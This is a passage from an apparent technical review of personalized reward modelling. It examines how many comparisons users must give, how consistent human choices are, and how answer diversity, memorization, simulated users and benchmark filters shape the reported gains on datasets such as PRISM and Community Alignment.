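Weighting can amplify opinions in the pool but can't add new ones. If everyone in a pool chose the religious reply, no set of weights could teach a reward model that some people prefer the secular one. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, give the general condition that every relevant kind of person in the target population must have some chance of being in the study. Sarig and colleagues give the example that weighting can't turn a survey of Americans into a survey of Canadians. PRISM contains only English speakers, so weighting can't make it represent people who don't speak English. Weighting also can't make up for viewpoints missing from the answers people compared.

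Demographic weighting also assumes that, within each group, people who took part would make similar choices to those who didn't. If older people who join online studies are unusually comfortable with technology, giving them more weight will make the sample look older without making its opinions more typical of older people. Learned weights don't need demographic labels for the pool, but they have the same problem if the people in the target set are unusual.

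Even with a perfect target, reweighting produces only a single average of people's preferences. In the example with groups A and B, the weighted reward model can't be used to choose a reply for either group, whereas the unweighted model at least ranked the replies the way group A wanted.

Developers could get around this by learning separate weights for each target, such as an age group or country, and training a reward model on each weighted version of the pool. This would produce a pluralistic set of reward models that learned mostly from the large pool. If 250 comparisons were enough for each target, about six typical PRISM participants could supply them. But six people could hardly represent a country, and their choices would probably be noisier than STEM judgements. To learn weights for one person, developers would have only that person's 41 or so pairs.

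## How many comparisons a user must give

Forty-one pairs per person are too few to determine 4,096 weights, but they might be enough to determine eight if other people's comparisons have already determined the features those weights apply to. A single figure for sample size doesn't show this, because the number of users, the number of comparisons from each and the overlap between users affect what can be learned in different ways.

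| Quantity | What it helps to estimate | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | The shared scoring functions and the range of tastes | 1,396 with conversations | 3,603 |
| Comparisons per user | That user's own weights | 19 turns (median) | 67 turns (median) |
| Users judging the same prompt | Whether people disagree about the same answers | Almost always one | At least ten for 2,582 prompts |

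### What more users can and cannot replace

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, worked out how far a model's loss on its training data can lie from its loss for the whole population. With $N$ users who give $n$ comparisons each, the main part of the gap is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}$$

Here $W$ measures how much the loss varies between one user's comparisons, and $B$ measures how much the average loss varies between users. More comparisons per user reduce only the first term, so if the set of users is fixed, some error remains however many comparisons they give.

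The same expression gives the standard error of a model's measured accuracy. Suppose a model is right 65% of the time, and its true accuracy for individual users varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 60,000 comparisons from 150 users, the standard error is 0.84 points. With the same total, it falls to 0.32 points for 1,500 users and to 0.20 points for 60,000 users who give one comparison each.

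Barreto and colleagues therefore favour many raters with few comparisons each. But if 60,000 raters each make only one comparison, the data can't show which preferences tend to occur in the same person, so a personalized model needs at least a few comparisons from each rater. Recording who made each comparison also matters. When the researchers trained a model without rater identities and then refitted only its last layer to each new user, it did no better than an unpersonalized model.

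*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the population's average score for an answer. Suppose three people score answer A 1 point above B, and a fourth scores it 4 points below. A wins 55% of their choices, although B has the higher average score. A would also win 55% if all four people scored A 0.2 points above B.

Each user must also give a minimum number of comparisons, however many users there are. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) studies users who each prefer answers closer to their own ideal point, where everyone shares the same unknown measure of distance. If each answer is a list of $d$ numbers, each new user's ideal point adds $d$ unknowns. Moving that point can explain up to $d$ of the user's comparisons under any measure of distance. So in general, even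 infinitely many users with $d$ or fewer comparisons each reveal nothing about the shared measure.

When each answer is represented by 4,096 numbers, PRISM and Community Alignment fall far below that limit. Wang and colleagues show that the shared measure can still be learned if the answers fall into groups that each vary in only a few ways. Another solution is to restrict where the ideal points can lie, as PAL does.

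Overlap also helps separate differences in taste from differences in prompts. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so if Ana prefers long replies and Ben short ones, the reason may be that Ana asks about history and Ben asks for recipes. Having both judge the same replies to the same prompt rules out that explanation. Eldagla and colleagues had all their artificial users judge the same pool of answers for a similar reason. If each user had judged only answers written for that user, one shared scoring function could have predicted the choices based on whom each answer was written for.

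Overlap doesn't show whether a disagreement will last, though. If ten annotators split five to five, they may belong to two camps, or all ten may be indifferent and picking at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that anonymous forced choices can't separate these cases and examines what letting people abstain would add. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise describes research suggesting that finding hidden groups may require richer feedback than pairwise choices.

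### PAL's theoretical result

Chen et al. prove that sharing prototype users can greatly reduce the number of comparisons each person must give. Let $D$ be the number of entries in the backbone's representation and $K$ the number of prototypes. For seen users, the loss exceeds the best achievable loss by at most an amount that grows like

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + KD + KN}{Nn}}$$

if we ignore constants and logarithms. The $D^2$ comes from the shared measure of which answers are similar, $KD$ from the prototypes and $KN$ from the users' weights. All users contribute to estimating the first two. Once there are about $D^2$ users, the expression is close to $\sqrt{K/n}$, so the number of comparisons per user has to grow with $K$ and not with $D$. The earlier analysis in *One for All* (2022), which has no prototypes, requires a number that grows with $D$.

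For unseen users, the corresponding limit has two parts:

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}$$

The first part shrinks only as the number of seen users grows. If there were too few of them to determine the prototypes, the guarantee stays weak no matter how many comparisons a new user gives.

The proof assumes that the shared measure depends on a linear transformation of the representation, and that every user's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes. It also assumes that people compare randomly drawn answers spread evenly in all directions, and that training finds the best possible fit. Answers written by language models are much less evenly spread.

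The condition on the number of users is also hard to meet. For a representation with 4,096 entries, $D^2$ is about 17 million. Again ignoring constants, PRISM's 1,500 participants would be enough for about 38 entries and Community Alignment's 3,603 for about 60. The theorem gives a sufficient number of users, so a method may work with fewer, but the guarantee doesn't cover either dataset with all 4,096 entries.

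Chen et al.'s experiment on Reddit summaries is also an easy case, because PAL only had to tell which of two opposite types a person belonged to. In the version of the dataset they used, a majority group prefers longer summaries and a minority prefers shorter ones. With 10 comparisons from each unseen user, PAL reached 91.6%, compared with 55.3% for the previous best method, which was also personalized.

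### How much one choice can reveal

Information theory shows how quickly the task gets harder with more types and less consistent choices. Suppose a user's choices follow their type 70% of the time. One comparison then carries at most

$$1 + 0.7\log_2 0.7 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}$$

of information about the type. Distinguishing two equally common types with certainty takes one bit, four types take two bits and eight take three. Twenty comparisons carry at most 2.4 bits, enough to separate about five types. The median PRISM participant made judgements at 19 turns.

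This calculation assumes that the types are equally common, that every question divides them evenly and that errors are independent. It gives an upper limit that real methods will fall short of. Even with only two opposite types, the majority of 20 choices identifies the right type 97% of the time, and the majority of six only 84%. If each of a participant's six conversations provides about one independent comparison, the total is 0.7 bits, too little to separate two types reliably.

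On the same assumptions, the roughly four examples per new PRISM user in LoRe's test carry less than half a bit of information in total. The 50 pairs that didn't help new users in Eldagla and colleagues' few-shot test carry at most six bits.

Barreto and colleagues tested many more types of user. Each of their artificial users liked or disliked each of 13 features of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs, which gives 8,192 possible users. Their model, which has the same weighted-sum form as LoRe and PReF, predicted about 70% of new users' choices correctly after 10 examples. But these users never chose against their tastes, so each example could provide up to one bit of information. Identifying a user exactly takes 13 bits if likes and dislikes are equally common. If the users had followed their tastes only 70% of the time, identifying one exactly would take at least 110 comparisons.

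Information from other sources can replace some of the comparisons. If a user's written instructions correctly rule out three of four equally common types, they supply two bits of information, as much as 17 comparisons at 70% consistency.

Better questions would help too, because a comparison on which all types agree carries no information about a user's type. If only one in four comparisons divides the types, 20 comparisons carry 0.6 bits instead of 2.4. If developers find questions where a user's type predicts their choice 90% of the time, each comparison carries up to 0.53 bits, and 20 comparisons could in principle separate more than 1,500 types.

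Liu and colleagues give a related rule for estimating continuous weights. In a Bradley–Terry model, the information from a comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)\,c^2$, where $c$ is how much the two answers differ in the quality of interest and $p$ is the probability that the user picks one of them. Suppose a user's weight on warmth is 1. A pair that differs by 1 point in warmth provides 0.20 units of information, and a pair that differs by 2 points provides 0.42. At 4 points, the figure falls to 0.28 because the user would nearly always pick the warmer answer.

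### How consistently people repeat their choices

The 70% in these calculations reflects both that a type describes a person only roughly and that people don't always choose the same way twice. Even a perfect model of a person's tastes couldn't predict this inconsistency.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people repeat their choices between AI answers. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 51 times, or 68%. The rate was 74% for pairs where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The study may have counted a switch to "about the same" as a changed choice, which would make reversals seem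 more common than they were.

We can use the 68% repeat rate to estimate the highest accuracy any model could reach on such pairs. If a person picks their favoured answer with probability $q$ each time, they make the same choice twice with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. That is 68% when $q$ is 80%, so a perfect model would be right 80% of the time. But people could also be certain about 36% of the pairs and pick at random on the rest. They would again repeat 68% of their choices, but a perfect model would be right only 68% of the time. The highest possible accuracy is therefore between 68% and 80% if people's tastes stayed the same over the three days.

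If PRISM participants are similarly consistent, a shared model's 64% is fairly close to the limit, and personalization could add at most 4 to 16 points. This estimate is rough. With 75 comparisons, the 95% interval for the 68% runs from about 57% to 79%, and the researchers selected pairs that differed substantially, while PRISM did not.

People seem more consistent when they judge how similar two answers are. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed, and no rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. So some of the inconsistency in people's choices probably comes from what they want, not from how they perceive the answers. This needn't conflict with the stable written instructions in PRISM-X, since a general preference can stay the same without settling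 many individual choices.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found that people can lose track of their choices almost immediately. Fifty annotators picked the better of two AI answers and then explained why, but on some trials the page showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One annotator praised the accuracy of an answer they had just rejected, which confused Lucifer with a planet. The result suggests that many of these choices don't reflect firm preferences, although some annotators may have noticed a swap without objecting, and those who missed one might still make the same choice again.

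Inconsistent choices harm a shared model less than a personal one, because errors in thousands of people's comparisons partly cancel out. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the labels in a large preference dataset, a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Errors concentrated on the closest pairs did far more harm than the same number of errors on clear pairs, and people are probably least consistent on close pairs. If a user gives only 20 comparisons, a few such errors can change which type fits best.

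### When each user gives thousands of comparisons

If people gave enough comparisons, nobody would need shared structure. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods in that situation. They considered PRISM too small to model individual annotators and used three datasets with only five to eight users each:

| Dataset | Samples | Users | Pairs with any disagreement |
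|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 53,000 | 6, simulated with opposing wishes | 100% |
| Reddit summaries | 179,000 | 5 people | 49% |
| PersonalLLM | 333,000 | 8, simulated by reward models | 87% |

The best method learned a code for each user and a scoring function common to everyone. It improved by up to 6% on training a separate reward model for each user, which came second overall. The methods differed by as much as 36% where users strongly disagreed, but nearly all of them performed about equally well on the Reddit summaries, including the single model shared by all users. Personalization therefore helped little on the only data from real people, even though each person supplied thousands of comparisons.

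More comparisons generally raised accuracy, but on P-SOUPS they didn't help a model that received the user's identity as a label in the prompt, or Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which learns to infer preferences from a few examples. Dong and colleagues think this is because both methods struggle when users disagree strongly.

GPO did much better with new users on PersonalLLM. With 30 to 300 pairs from each user, it approached the accuracy of separate models trained on each user's full data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was only slightly better than using the shared model. These results support few-shot adaptation in principle, but the simulated users were perfectly consistent, so 30 pairs from them contain much more information than 30 from a person.

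Pooling also worked less well for the most unusual PersonalLLM user, who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The shared model worked poorly for this user and a separate model worked well, but the pooled method that did best on average only partly captured their preferences. *EXACT*'s weak results with separate models suggest that they aren't a realistic alternative for PRISM users.

Fitting a reward model closely to individuals could also make it less accurate on safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already judged both well, trained it further on individual users' preferences, and tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons with agreed answers. Accuracy on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% after training on the two simulated datasets, but hardly changed after training on the Reddit summaries. Testing a personal model only on its user's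 choices wouldn't detect such losses. Methods that keep the backbone frozen and fit only a few weights per user might lose less accuracy, but this experiment didn't test them.

### What 15 held-out pairs can show

Comparisons are also needed to test a model, and here small numbers per person are an even greater limitation. In Eldagla and colleagues' PRISM experiment, the median participant had 15 held-out pairs. If a model is right 63% of the time, the standard error of its accuracy on 15 independent pairs is

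$$\sqrt{\frac{0.63 \times 0.37}{15}} \approx 0.12$$

or 12 points. A 95% interval for that participant would run from about 39% to 87%. Across all 15,754 held-out pairs, the standard error is only 0.4 points. Pairs from the same person aren't fully independent, so the true figure is somewhat larger. If accuracy varies between users with a standard deviation of 10 points, it is about 0.5.

Testing two models on the same pairs gives a more precise comparison, because only the pairs where their predictions differ affect the gap in accuracy. If a personalized and a shared model differ on 10% of pairs, the standard error of that gap is about 0.25 points on the full PRISM test set. An 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level requires a gain of about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.7 points. The experiment could therefore have detected an average gain of 1 point.

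For one participant with 15 pairs, the standard error is 8 points, and the gain would have to be 23 points to be detectable. Two models that differ on 10% of pairs can differ in accuracy by at most 10 points, so a test on this participant couldn't realistically confirm that personalization helped.

Gains are only slightly easier to detect in small subgroups. Twenty people with 15 pairs each provide 300 pairs, enough to detect a gain of about 5 points. The gains reported on PRISM are mostly 2 points or less, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 2,000 pairs, or 130 people with 15 each. A result showing either no gain or a 2-point gain from personalization in a group of 20 people is therefore nearly uninformative.

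Collecting more pairs from the same people doesn't solve this. Suppose researchers hold out 15 people from a country and test a model on 41 pairs from each. Treating the 615 pairs as independent gives a standard error of 1.9 points, but if accuracy varies between people by 10 points, as before, the standard error for the country's population is 3.2 points. It would still be 2.6 points if each of the 15 people gave an unlimited number of pairs.

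Researchers who check many subgroups also run a high risk of finding gains that aren't there. If personalization made no difference to anyone, 20 independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one significant result 64% of the time. Before claiming that personalization helps a particular religious or national minority, researchers therefore need to test it on new members of that group, and they need to choose the group before anyone looks at the results.

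## Whether the compared answers differ enough to show what people want

More comparisons reveal a person's preference only if the answers differ in what that preference is about. Suppose Ana, who would like a reply that affirms her faith, tells a chatbot that she is struggling with a loss. One reply explains that healing takes time and the other suggests calling a friend. Ana picks the second because it is warmer, and Ben, who wants a secular reply, picks it for the same reason. We learn nothing from these choices about their religious preferences, and a thousand more like them wouldn't help. The information a comparison gives about this preference is $p(1-p)\,c^2$, and here $c$, the difference in religious content, is zero.

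Zhang and colleagues argue that existing preference datasets consist largely of comparisons between answers that differ too little to show what people want. If they are right, collecting more of the same data won't make personalized reward models work, and developers should change how they generate the answers.

### People's choices and models' answers

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of five countries, in samples matched to the national population, to compare what people want with what models write. They used two value dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

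Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with public speaking, and picked one of four answers. Two answers came from opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was Llama 3.3's default answer. Picking a secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, a balanced answer 0.5, and a traditional or survival answer 0. A participant's score on each dimension was the average over their choices, excluding default answers.

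The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged where each answer fell. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side, while 59% of people leaned further towards tradition, survival or both than any of the models did. The models also favoured secular-rational and self-expression values in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

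The 41% is weaker evidence that people disagree than it looks. About 70% of the prompts concerned these two dimensions, so a participant saw roughly seven prompts per dimension. Americans picked the default answer 61% of the time, so each score is based on only about three other choices. If people made those choices at random among the other three answers, 63% would average at least 0.5 on a given dimension and 40% would on both. If the lowest model scores are near 0.5, random choices would produce almost the same figure as the 41%.

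The similarity of the models doesn't depend on this, because their scores average over many more answers. But people chose the default answer more often than the 25% expected from random choice, which suggests that many were fairly content with what models already write.

### Independent and contrasting answers

Developers usually sample candidate answers independently, so one answer doesn't influence the next. On the survey prompts, four independent answers from one model included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time, averaged across models.

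Suppose a model writes a traditional answer to any prompt with probability 4%. The chance of at least one in a set of four is

$$1 - (1 - 0.04)^4 \approx 0.15$$

At that rate, a set would need 23 independent answers to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one. Few annotators would read 23 answers to one question. A typical PRISM participant, with six opening turns, would see about one set of answers that included a traditional one.

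Raising the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, mostly changes the wording of the answers. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four GPT-4o replies to a user who was procrastinating and wanted to chat, all four began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. Using several models doesn't help much if they all tend to give the same kind of answer.

The alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which an answer of one kind makes others of that kind less likely to appear in the same set. Zhang and colleagues do this with a simple prompt that tells one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. The model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. In the procrastination example, the model now welcomed the human connection in one reply, turned to the unfinished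 task in another, suggested working for just five minutes in a third, and defended slowing down in the fourth. Across the survey prompts, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%.

### Learning values from different sets of answers

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether contrasting answers make values easier to learn. They used 5,463 opening prompts from PRISM for training and another 608 for testing, with three sets of answers: PRISM's original answers from 21 models, independent answers from Llama 3.3, and contrasting answers from the same Llama model. GPT-4o simulated an annotator who always prefers one thing, such as the most traditional answer. Since the prompts and the annotator stayed the same, any difference in results had to come from the answers.

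They adapted chat models in four ways. Prompt steering puts ten preferred answers in the model's prompt. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate preferred answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected ones. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, rewards new answers that the judge rates closer to the target value than an answer from the dataset.

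The win rate is how often GPT-4o rated the adapted model's answer closer to the target value than the original model's, so 50% means no change. The table gives win rates in per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first with PRISM's original answers and then with contrasting ones. DPO and GRPO started from the fine-tuned model.

| Method | Secular-rational | Traditional | Self-expression | Survival |
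|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 50.2 → 53.8 | 51.1 → 52.5 | 54.5 → 77.0 | 49.4 → 42.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.9 → 57.0 | 56.3 → 69.6 | 52.3 → 77.1 | 61.4 → 73.9 |
| DPO | 52.7 → 70.1 | 56.3 → 81.2 | 63.2 → 95.8 | 61.6 → 80.8 |
| GRPO | 49.9 → 64.4 | 58.3 → 82.7 | 53.8 → 87.7 | 65.0 → 79.6 |

Results for a 70-billion-parameter model were similar. Averaged over both model sizes and the three methods that involve training, the win rate was 56% with PRISM's answers and 75% with contrasting ones. Independent answers from Llama 3.3 averaged 53%, so the improvement came from the contrast, not from a newer model. Contrasting answers beat PRISM's in 31 of 32 comparisons; the exception was prompt steering towards survival values with the smaller model.

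The judge's handling of ties helps explain the poor results with independent answers. When several answers were equally traditional, the judge chose among them arbitrarily, so much of the training data was random. Zhang and colleagues describe the methods as failing on PRISM, which is a little too strong, since win rates reached 65% for survival values. Still, even thousands of comparisons from an annotator who cared about only one value could teach the models little. For these two dimensions, then, the content of the answers limited learning more than the number of comparisons did.

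The experiment provides much less evidence that contrasting answers would reveal what real people want. The training used no human choices, and the judge matched hand labels only 86% of the time on one dimension and 78% on the other. The methods also had to learn a single value from thousands of choices, whereas personalization requires learning one person's taste from a few dozen. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their positive result is the weaker one, because they tested only two dimensions and people differ in many other ways.

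### What reward models memorize

When answers hardly differ in values, a reward model has to predict people's choices from whatever else differs. To find out what that is, Verhoeven and colleagues measured how much a model's prediction for each pair depends on having seen that pair in training. They trained the same small reward model on 25 overlapping portions of each dataset, including all of a given user's pairs in 20 of these runs and holding them all out of the other five. A pair's memorization score is the difference this makes to the average probability that the models give the user's actual choice. For example, an average of 95% after training on the pair and 55% otherwise would give a score of 0.40.

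A second model predicted these scores from facts about the pair and the user, and from automatic labels for features such as length, emotion and flattery. In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which models had written the two answers. The reward models were never given that information, but they could infer it from style. The reward models' ranking of the 21 models agreed closely with the participants' ranking, with a rank correlation above 0.8. When a choice fitted this ranking, the reward models predicted it well even on held-out pairs, but they had to memorize many of the choices that went against it.

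A reward model can seem to understand preferences when it has only learned to recognize which model wrote an answer. Suppose people choose one model's answers 70% of the time because they are more informative, and that model also tends to open with a particular phrase. A reward model that rewards the phrase will be right about 70% of the time on held-out PRISM pairs, because the same models wrote those answers. But it won't help choose between two answers from a new chatbot that always or never uses the phrase.

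A personalized model can make the same mistake. If Ana often picks answers from the model that uses the phrase, her latent user type may come to include a liking for it, even if she has never noticed the phrase. Her held-out choices would seem to confirm that liking. To rule this out, researchers would have to test on answers from models that wrote none of the training answers. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out answering models or user groups.

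A single model wrote all the answers in Community Alignment, so reward models can't use this shortcut there. How much annotators agreed on an answer best predicted memorization in that dataset, followed by facts about the user. Much of the effect of those facts came from annotators with at most a secondary education. The reward models predicted this group's choices poorly unless they had trained on those choices.

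Verhoeven and colleagues found that the group differed from other annotators in when its members were recruited, not in English proficiency or topics. Nearly all of them had joined in a second wave, which Zhang and colleagues ran in September and October 2025, about five months after the first, to reach people the first had missed. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorize how the dataset was collected.

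Education and wave coincide almost completely. If conditioning on education helps a model predict the second wave's held-out choices, the model may have learned what less educated people want, or it may have learned to correct for some change in the task. These annotators may also have chosen less consistently, in which case a model could memorize their random choices but not predict new ones. The few less educated annotators from the first wave could help separate these possibilities.

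The experiment probably overstates how much ordinary reward models memorize, because the researchers trained for three passes over the data although accuracy was best after one. By the third pass, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The predictors are also only associations, so they don't establish what the reward models use.

### Why contrasting answers may still hide individual tastes

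Eldagla and colleagues found that fitting individual annotators in Community Alignment gave no improvement over a shared model, even though Zhang and colleagues built that dataset with contrasting answers. This suggests that similar answers are not the only obstacle to personalization.

The two findings are compatible because a comparison reveals a value only if the answers differ in it and the person chooses based on that difference. GPT-4o always chose based on the assigned value, but people may choose based on clarity or detail even when the answers express opposite values. The artificial users on whom Eldagla and colleagues successfully tested their method met both conditions. Each prompt had 20 answers, written to be high or low in one of ten qualities, and the researchers discarded pairs where a user would have had almost no preference. Community Alignment was designed to meet only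 the first condition, that the answers differ, and it may not fully do so.

In the dataset's opening turns, only three of the four answers contrast, and the fourth is Llama's default, the kind that was so popular in the survey. The pre-written prompts also leave out politics, health and human rights, where values might matter most, although annotators could raise these in their own prompts. Verhoeven and colleagues struggled to find features that distinguished the dataset's easy pairs from its hard ones, probably because one model wrote all the answers and the differences are subtle. Researchers could check for weak contrast by labelling the values in each answer and refitting the personal weights only on turns where the values clearly differ. If the weights help only on those turns, the dataset needs more contrast.

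The frozen backbone might also not clearly represent differences that are obvious to a reader. Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of answers that differed in one quality, then used the pairs to find the direction in the backbone's representation that corresponds to each quality. The directions for "values" and "safety" had a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical. A reward model built on such a representation might not reliably distinguish an answer with different values from an unsafe one. This evidence is tentative, because the directions changed considerably when another language model wrote the pairs. A more direct check would be to train a simple classifier on the backbone's representations to distinguish traditional answers from secular ones. If the classifier fails, personal weights on that backbone will also be unable to distinguish them.

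The form of the feedback may also lose too much detail about people's preferences. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement between annotators, argues that pairwise choices lose nuances in people's preferences even when researchers keep each annotator's labels separate, and that ratings preserve more of them. Community Alignment records the same choice whether an annotator found the second-best answer nearly as good as the best or hated it. PRISM has ratings, but converting them into pairs discards the size of the differences. Fitting personal weights directly to the ratings, after correcting for how each participant uses the slider, would show whether the lost detail matters.

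Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies how the mix of users affects whether personalized methods can learn efficiently, assuming a weighted-sum reward like LoRe's. They can when users' weights, taken together, cover every direction in which an error could change the best answer. For example, if hardly anyone in a dataset cares about humour, a model can't learn from their choices which answers are funny, even where that would decide between the top two. If the condition holds, the total reward a simple learner loses through mistakes stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Otherwise, the loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

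Logarithmic growth is slow, so failing the condition would make personalization less efficient but wouldn't explain a complete lack of benefit. Kang also considers only answers that the original model can produce and that annotators may therefore see, which assumes much of the variety that Zhang and colleagues found missing. Still, the main Community Alignment experiment used only 200 annotators, all judging in English, and a larger group might cover more directions. Adding the other countries may help less than expected, because the survey found large differences within each country but similar distributions across all five.

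Finally, people's choices may not reflect their values consistently enough for anyone to infer those values. Researchers could test this without training a reward model by labeling the values in Community Alignment's answers, splitting each annotator's conversations into two halves, and checking whether people who choose more traditional answers in one half also do so in the other.

Suppose each half contains 20 choices between a traditional and a secular answer. If annotators' underlying rates of choosing the traditional answer averaged 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the correlation between halves would be about 0.66. If everyone had the same rate, it would be about zero. A strong correlation would mean that annotators have individual tastes that the backbone or the fitting method misses. If the correlation were near zero, these choices would contain no stable individual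 preferences on this dimension for a better reward model to find.

A new experiment could better separate the effect of the answers from that of the people. The same participants would compare independent answers to some prompts and contrasting answers to others, with the prompts assigned at random, and would judge some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. If people choose the same answer more reliably when the answers contrast, and personalization helps only on those prompts, then similar answers have been obscuring real differences in what people want. If their choices are reliable on both kinds of prompt and personalization still doesn't help, the more likely causes are shared tastes or a reward model that can't represent the differences.

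## Whether reported gains hold for real users and for generated answers

Some of the largest reported gains from personalization come from simulated users, whose tastes researchers fixed in advance. Nearly all the accuracy figures measure how well a model ranks existing answers, but a chatbot has to write new ones. Gains on either kind of test may not carry over to real users.

### Simulated users

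Reward-basis methods do best on PersonalLLM, whose simulated users score answers with weighted mixtures of ten existing reward models. LoRe uses the same kind of formula when it has ten basis functions. Once a method has learned how the ten models score answers, it needs only nine free numbers to describe each simulated user.

The simulated users are also very consistent, which makes success on PersonalLLM weak evidence about real people. Lee and colleagues' 95.3% accuracy would be impossible if users reversed one choice in ten. Each simulated user applies the same weights to every prompt, while people may want different things in different situations. *EXACT* describes an annotator who preferred numbered steps for cooking lasagne and flowing prose for study tips, although the rejected lasagne answer contained no recipe, which may explain that choice better than its format does.

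The PReF experiments on PRISM also built in personal differences. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* describes how the researchers created the data:

1. They selected 2,262 controversial PRISM prompts and took an existing answer to each.
2. For each prompt, they picked a participant at random and had a language model rewrite the answer to suit that person's survey profile. The original and the rewritten answer formed a pair.
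3. GPT-4o then played 50 participants for each pair, which produced about 110,000 choices.

The rewriting made the answers differ in ways that the profiles mention. The judge also had to choose the better response for each user, under the instruction "Don't focus on which response is better in general". That instruction removes much of what a shared reward model learns from real comparisons. Because one language model simulated every user from profiles with the same fields, the choices probably varied in fewer ways than those of 1,500 real people would.

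With fewer than ten answers from each new user, PReF separated preferred from rejected replies 10% to 15% better than a shared model. After ten answers, its personalized replies beat unpersonalized ones 80.2% of the time, compared with 61.9% for replies that followed the participant's own written instructions. But a language model playing the participants also judged these comparisons, so PReF may have learned that model's preferences.

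Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, trained PReF on about 27,000 real PRISM comparisons instead. It ranked 62.7% of unseen participants' pairs correctly, compared with 64.5% for a shared model. There were at most about 2,000 test pairs, so the gap may be due to chance, but PReF's large advantage had disappeared. Rezk and colleagues point out that PReF's starting estimates are weaker when few people judge the same answers, so the result doesn't prove that real participants' preferences lack shared structure.

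### PReF's test with volunteers

PReF did better in a small test with real people. The 28 volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. The basis functions came from 84 simulated users rather than from PRISM. Each simulated user had two traits, such as a preference for concise or formal answers.

Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF chose the first 15 comparisons to learn the person's weights. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between GPT-4o's default answer and a personalized version of it. The researchers couldn't retrain GPT-4o, so they generated many rewrites of the default answer with random pairs of traits and picked the one that best fit the volunteer's weights. Volunteers preferred the personalized answer 67% of the time (95% interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

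People liked the answers, but the test doesn't show that the weights captured individual tastes. Volunteers from such similar backgrounds may all prefer, say, concise and confident answers, in which case one volunteer's weights would have worked for another. The rewriting may also have improved the answers for everyone. The experiment could have tested both explanations by showing volunteers some answers chosen with another person's weights, but it didn't.

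Some volunteers chose the personalized answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. If everyone had the same 67% chance of choosing it, only about 2% of people would choose it at least 14 times out of 15, so the volunteers probably differed in how much they liked the rewritten answers. But they could all have liked the same kind of rewrite, some more strongly than others.

### How filtering changes the measured benefit

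PersonalRewardBench uses real choices, but its filters affect how large a gain from personalization appears. Ryan and colleagues applied three to PRISM:

| Filter | Pairs left | Users left | Likely effect on the measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least five pairs per user, with clearly different ratings | 52,580 | 1,294 | Removes users with too little history and the noisiest choices |
| Only questions that leave room for taste | 26,663 | 734 | Removes pairs on which personalization could hardly help |
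| No pairs on which five AI judges all agree | 16,705 | 720 | Removes easy pairs that a shared model would usually get right |

P-GenRM beat a shared model by 2 points on the benchmark. If personalization makes no difference on the pairs that the last two filters removed, that lead corresponds to 0.6 points on the 52,580 pairs. The benchmark figure is still useful to a developer who wants to know how much personalization helps where tastes matter, but it overstates the gain for PRISM conversations as a whole.

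The last filter can also hide a benefit. It was meant to remove obvious and mistaken choices, but if someone's tastes differ from those of all five judges, it would remove the comparisons that show the difference.

The same filter lowers the scores of the judges used to build it. Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors. After we remove the pairs on which they all agree, each scores 64% on the rest, while a sixth judge of the same quality still scores 70%. Giving one of the five a different prompt could raise its score by a similar amount even if the prompt contained nothing useful about the user.

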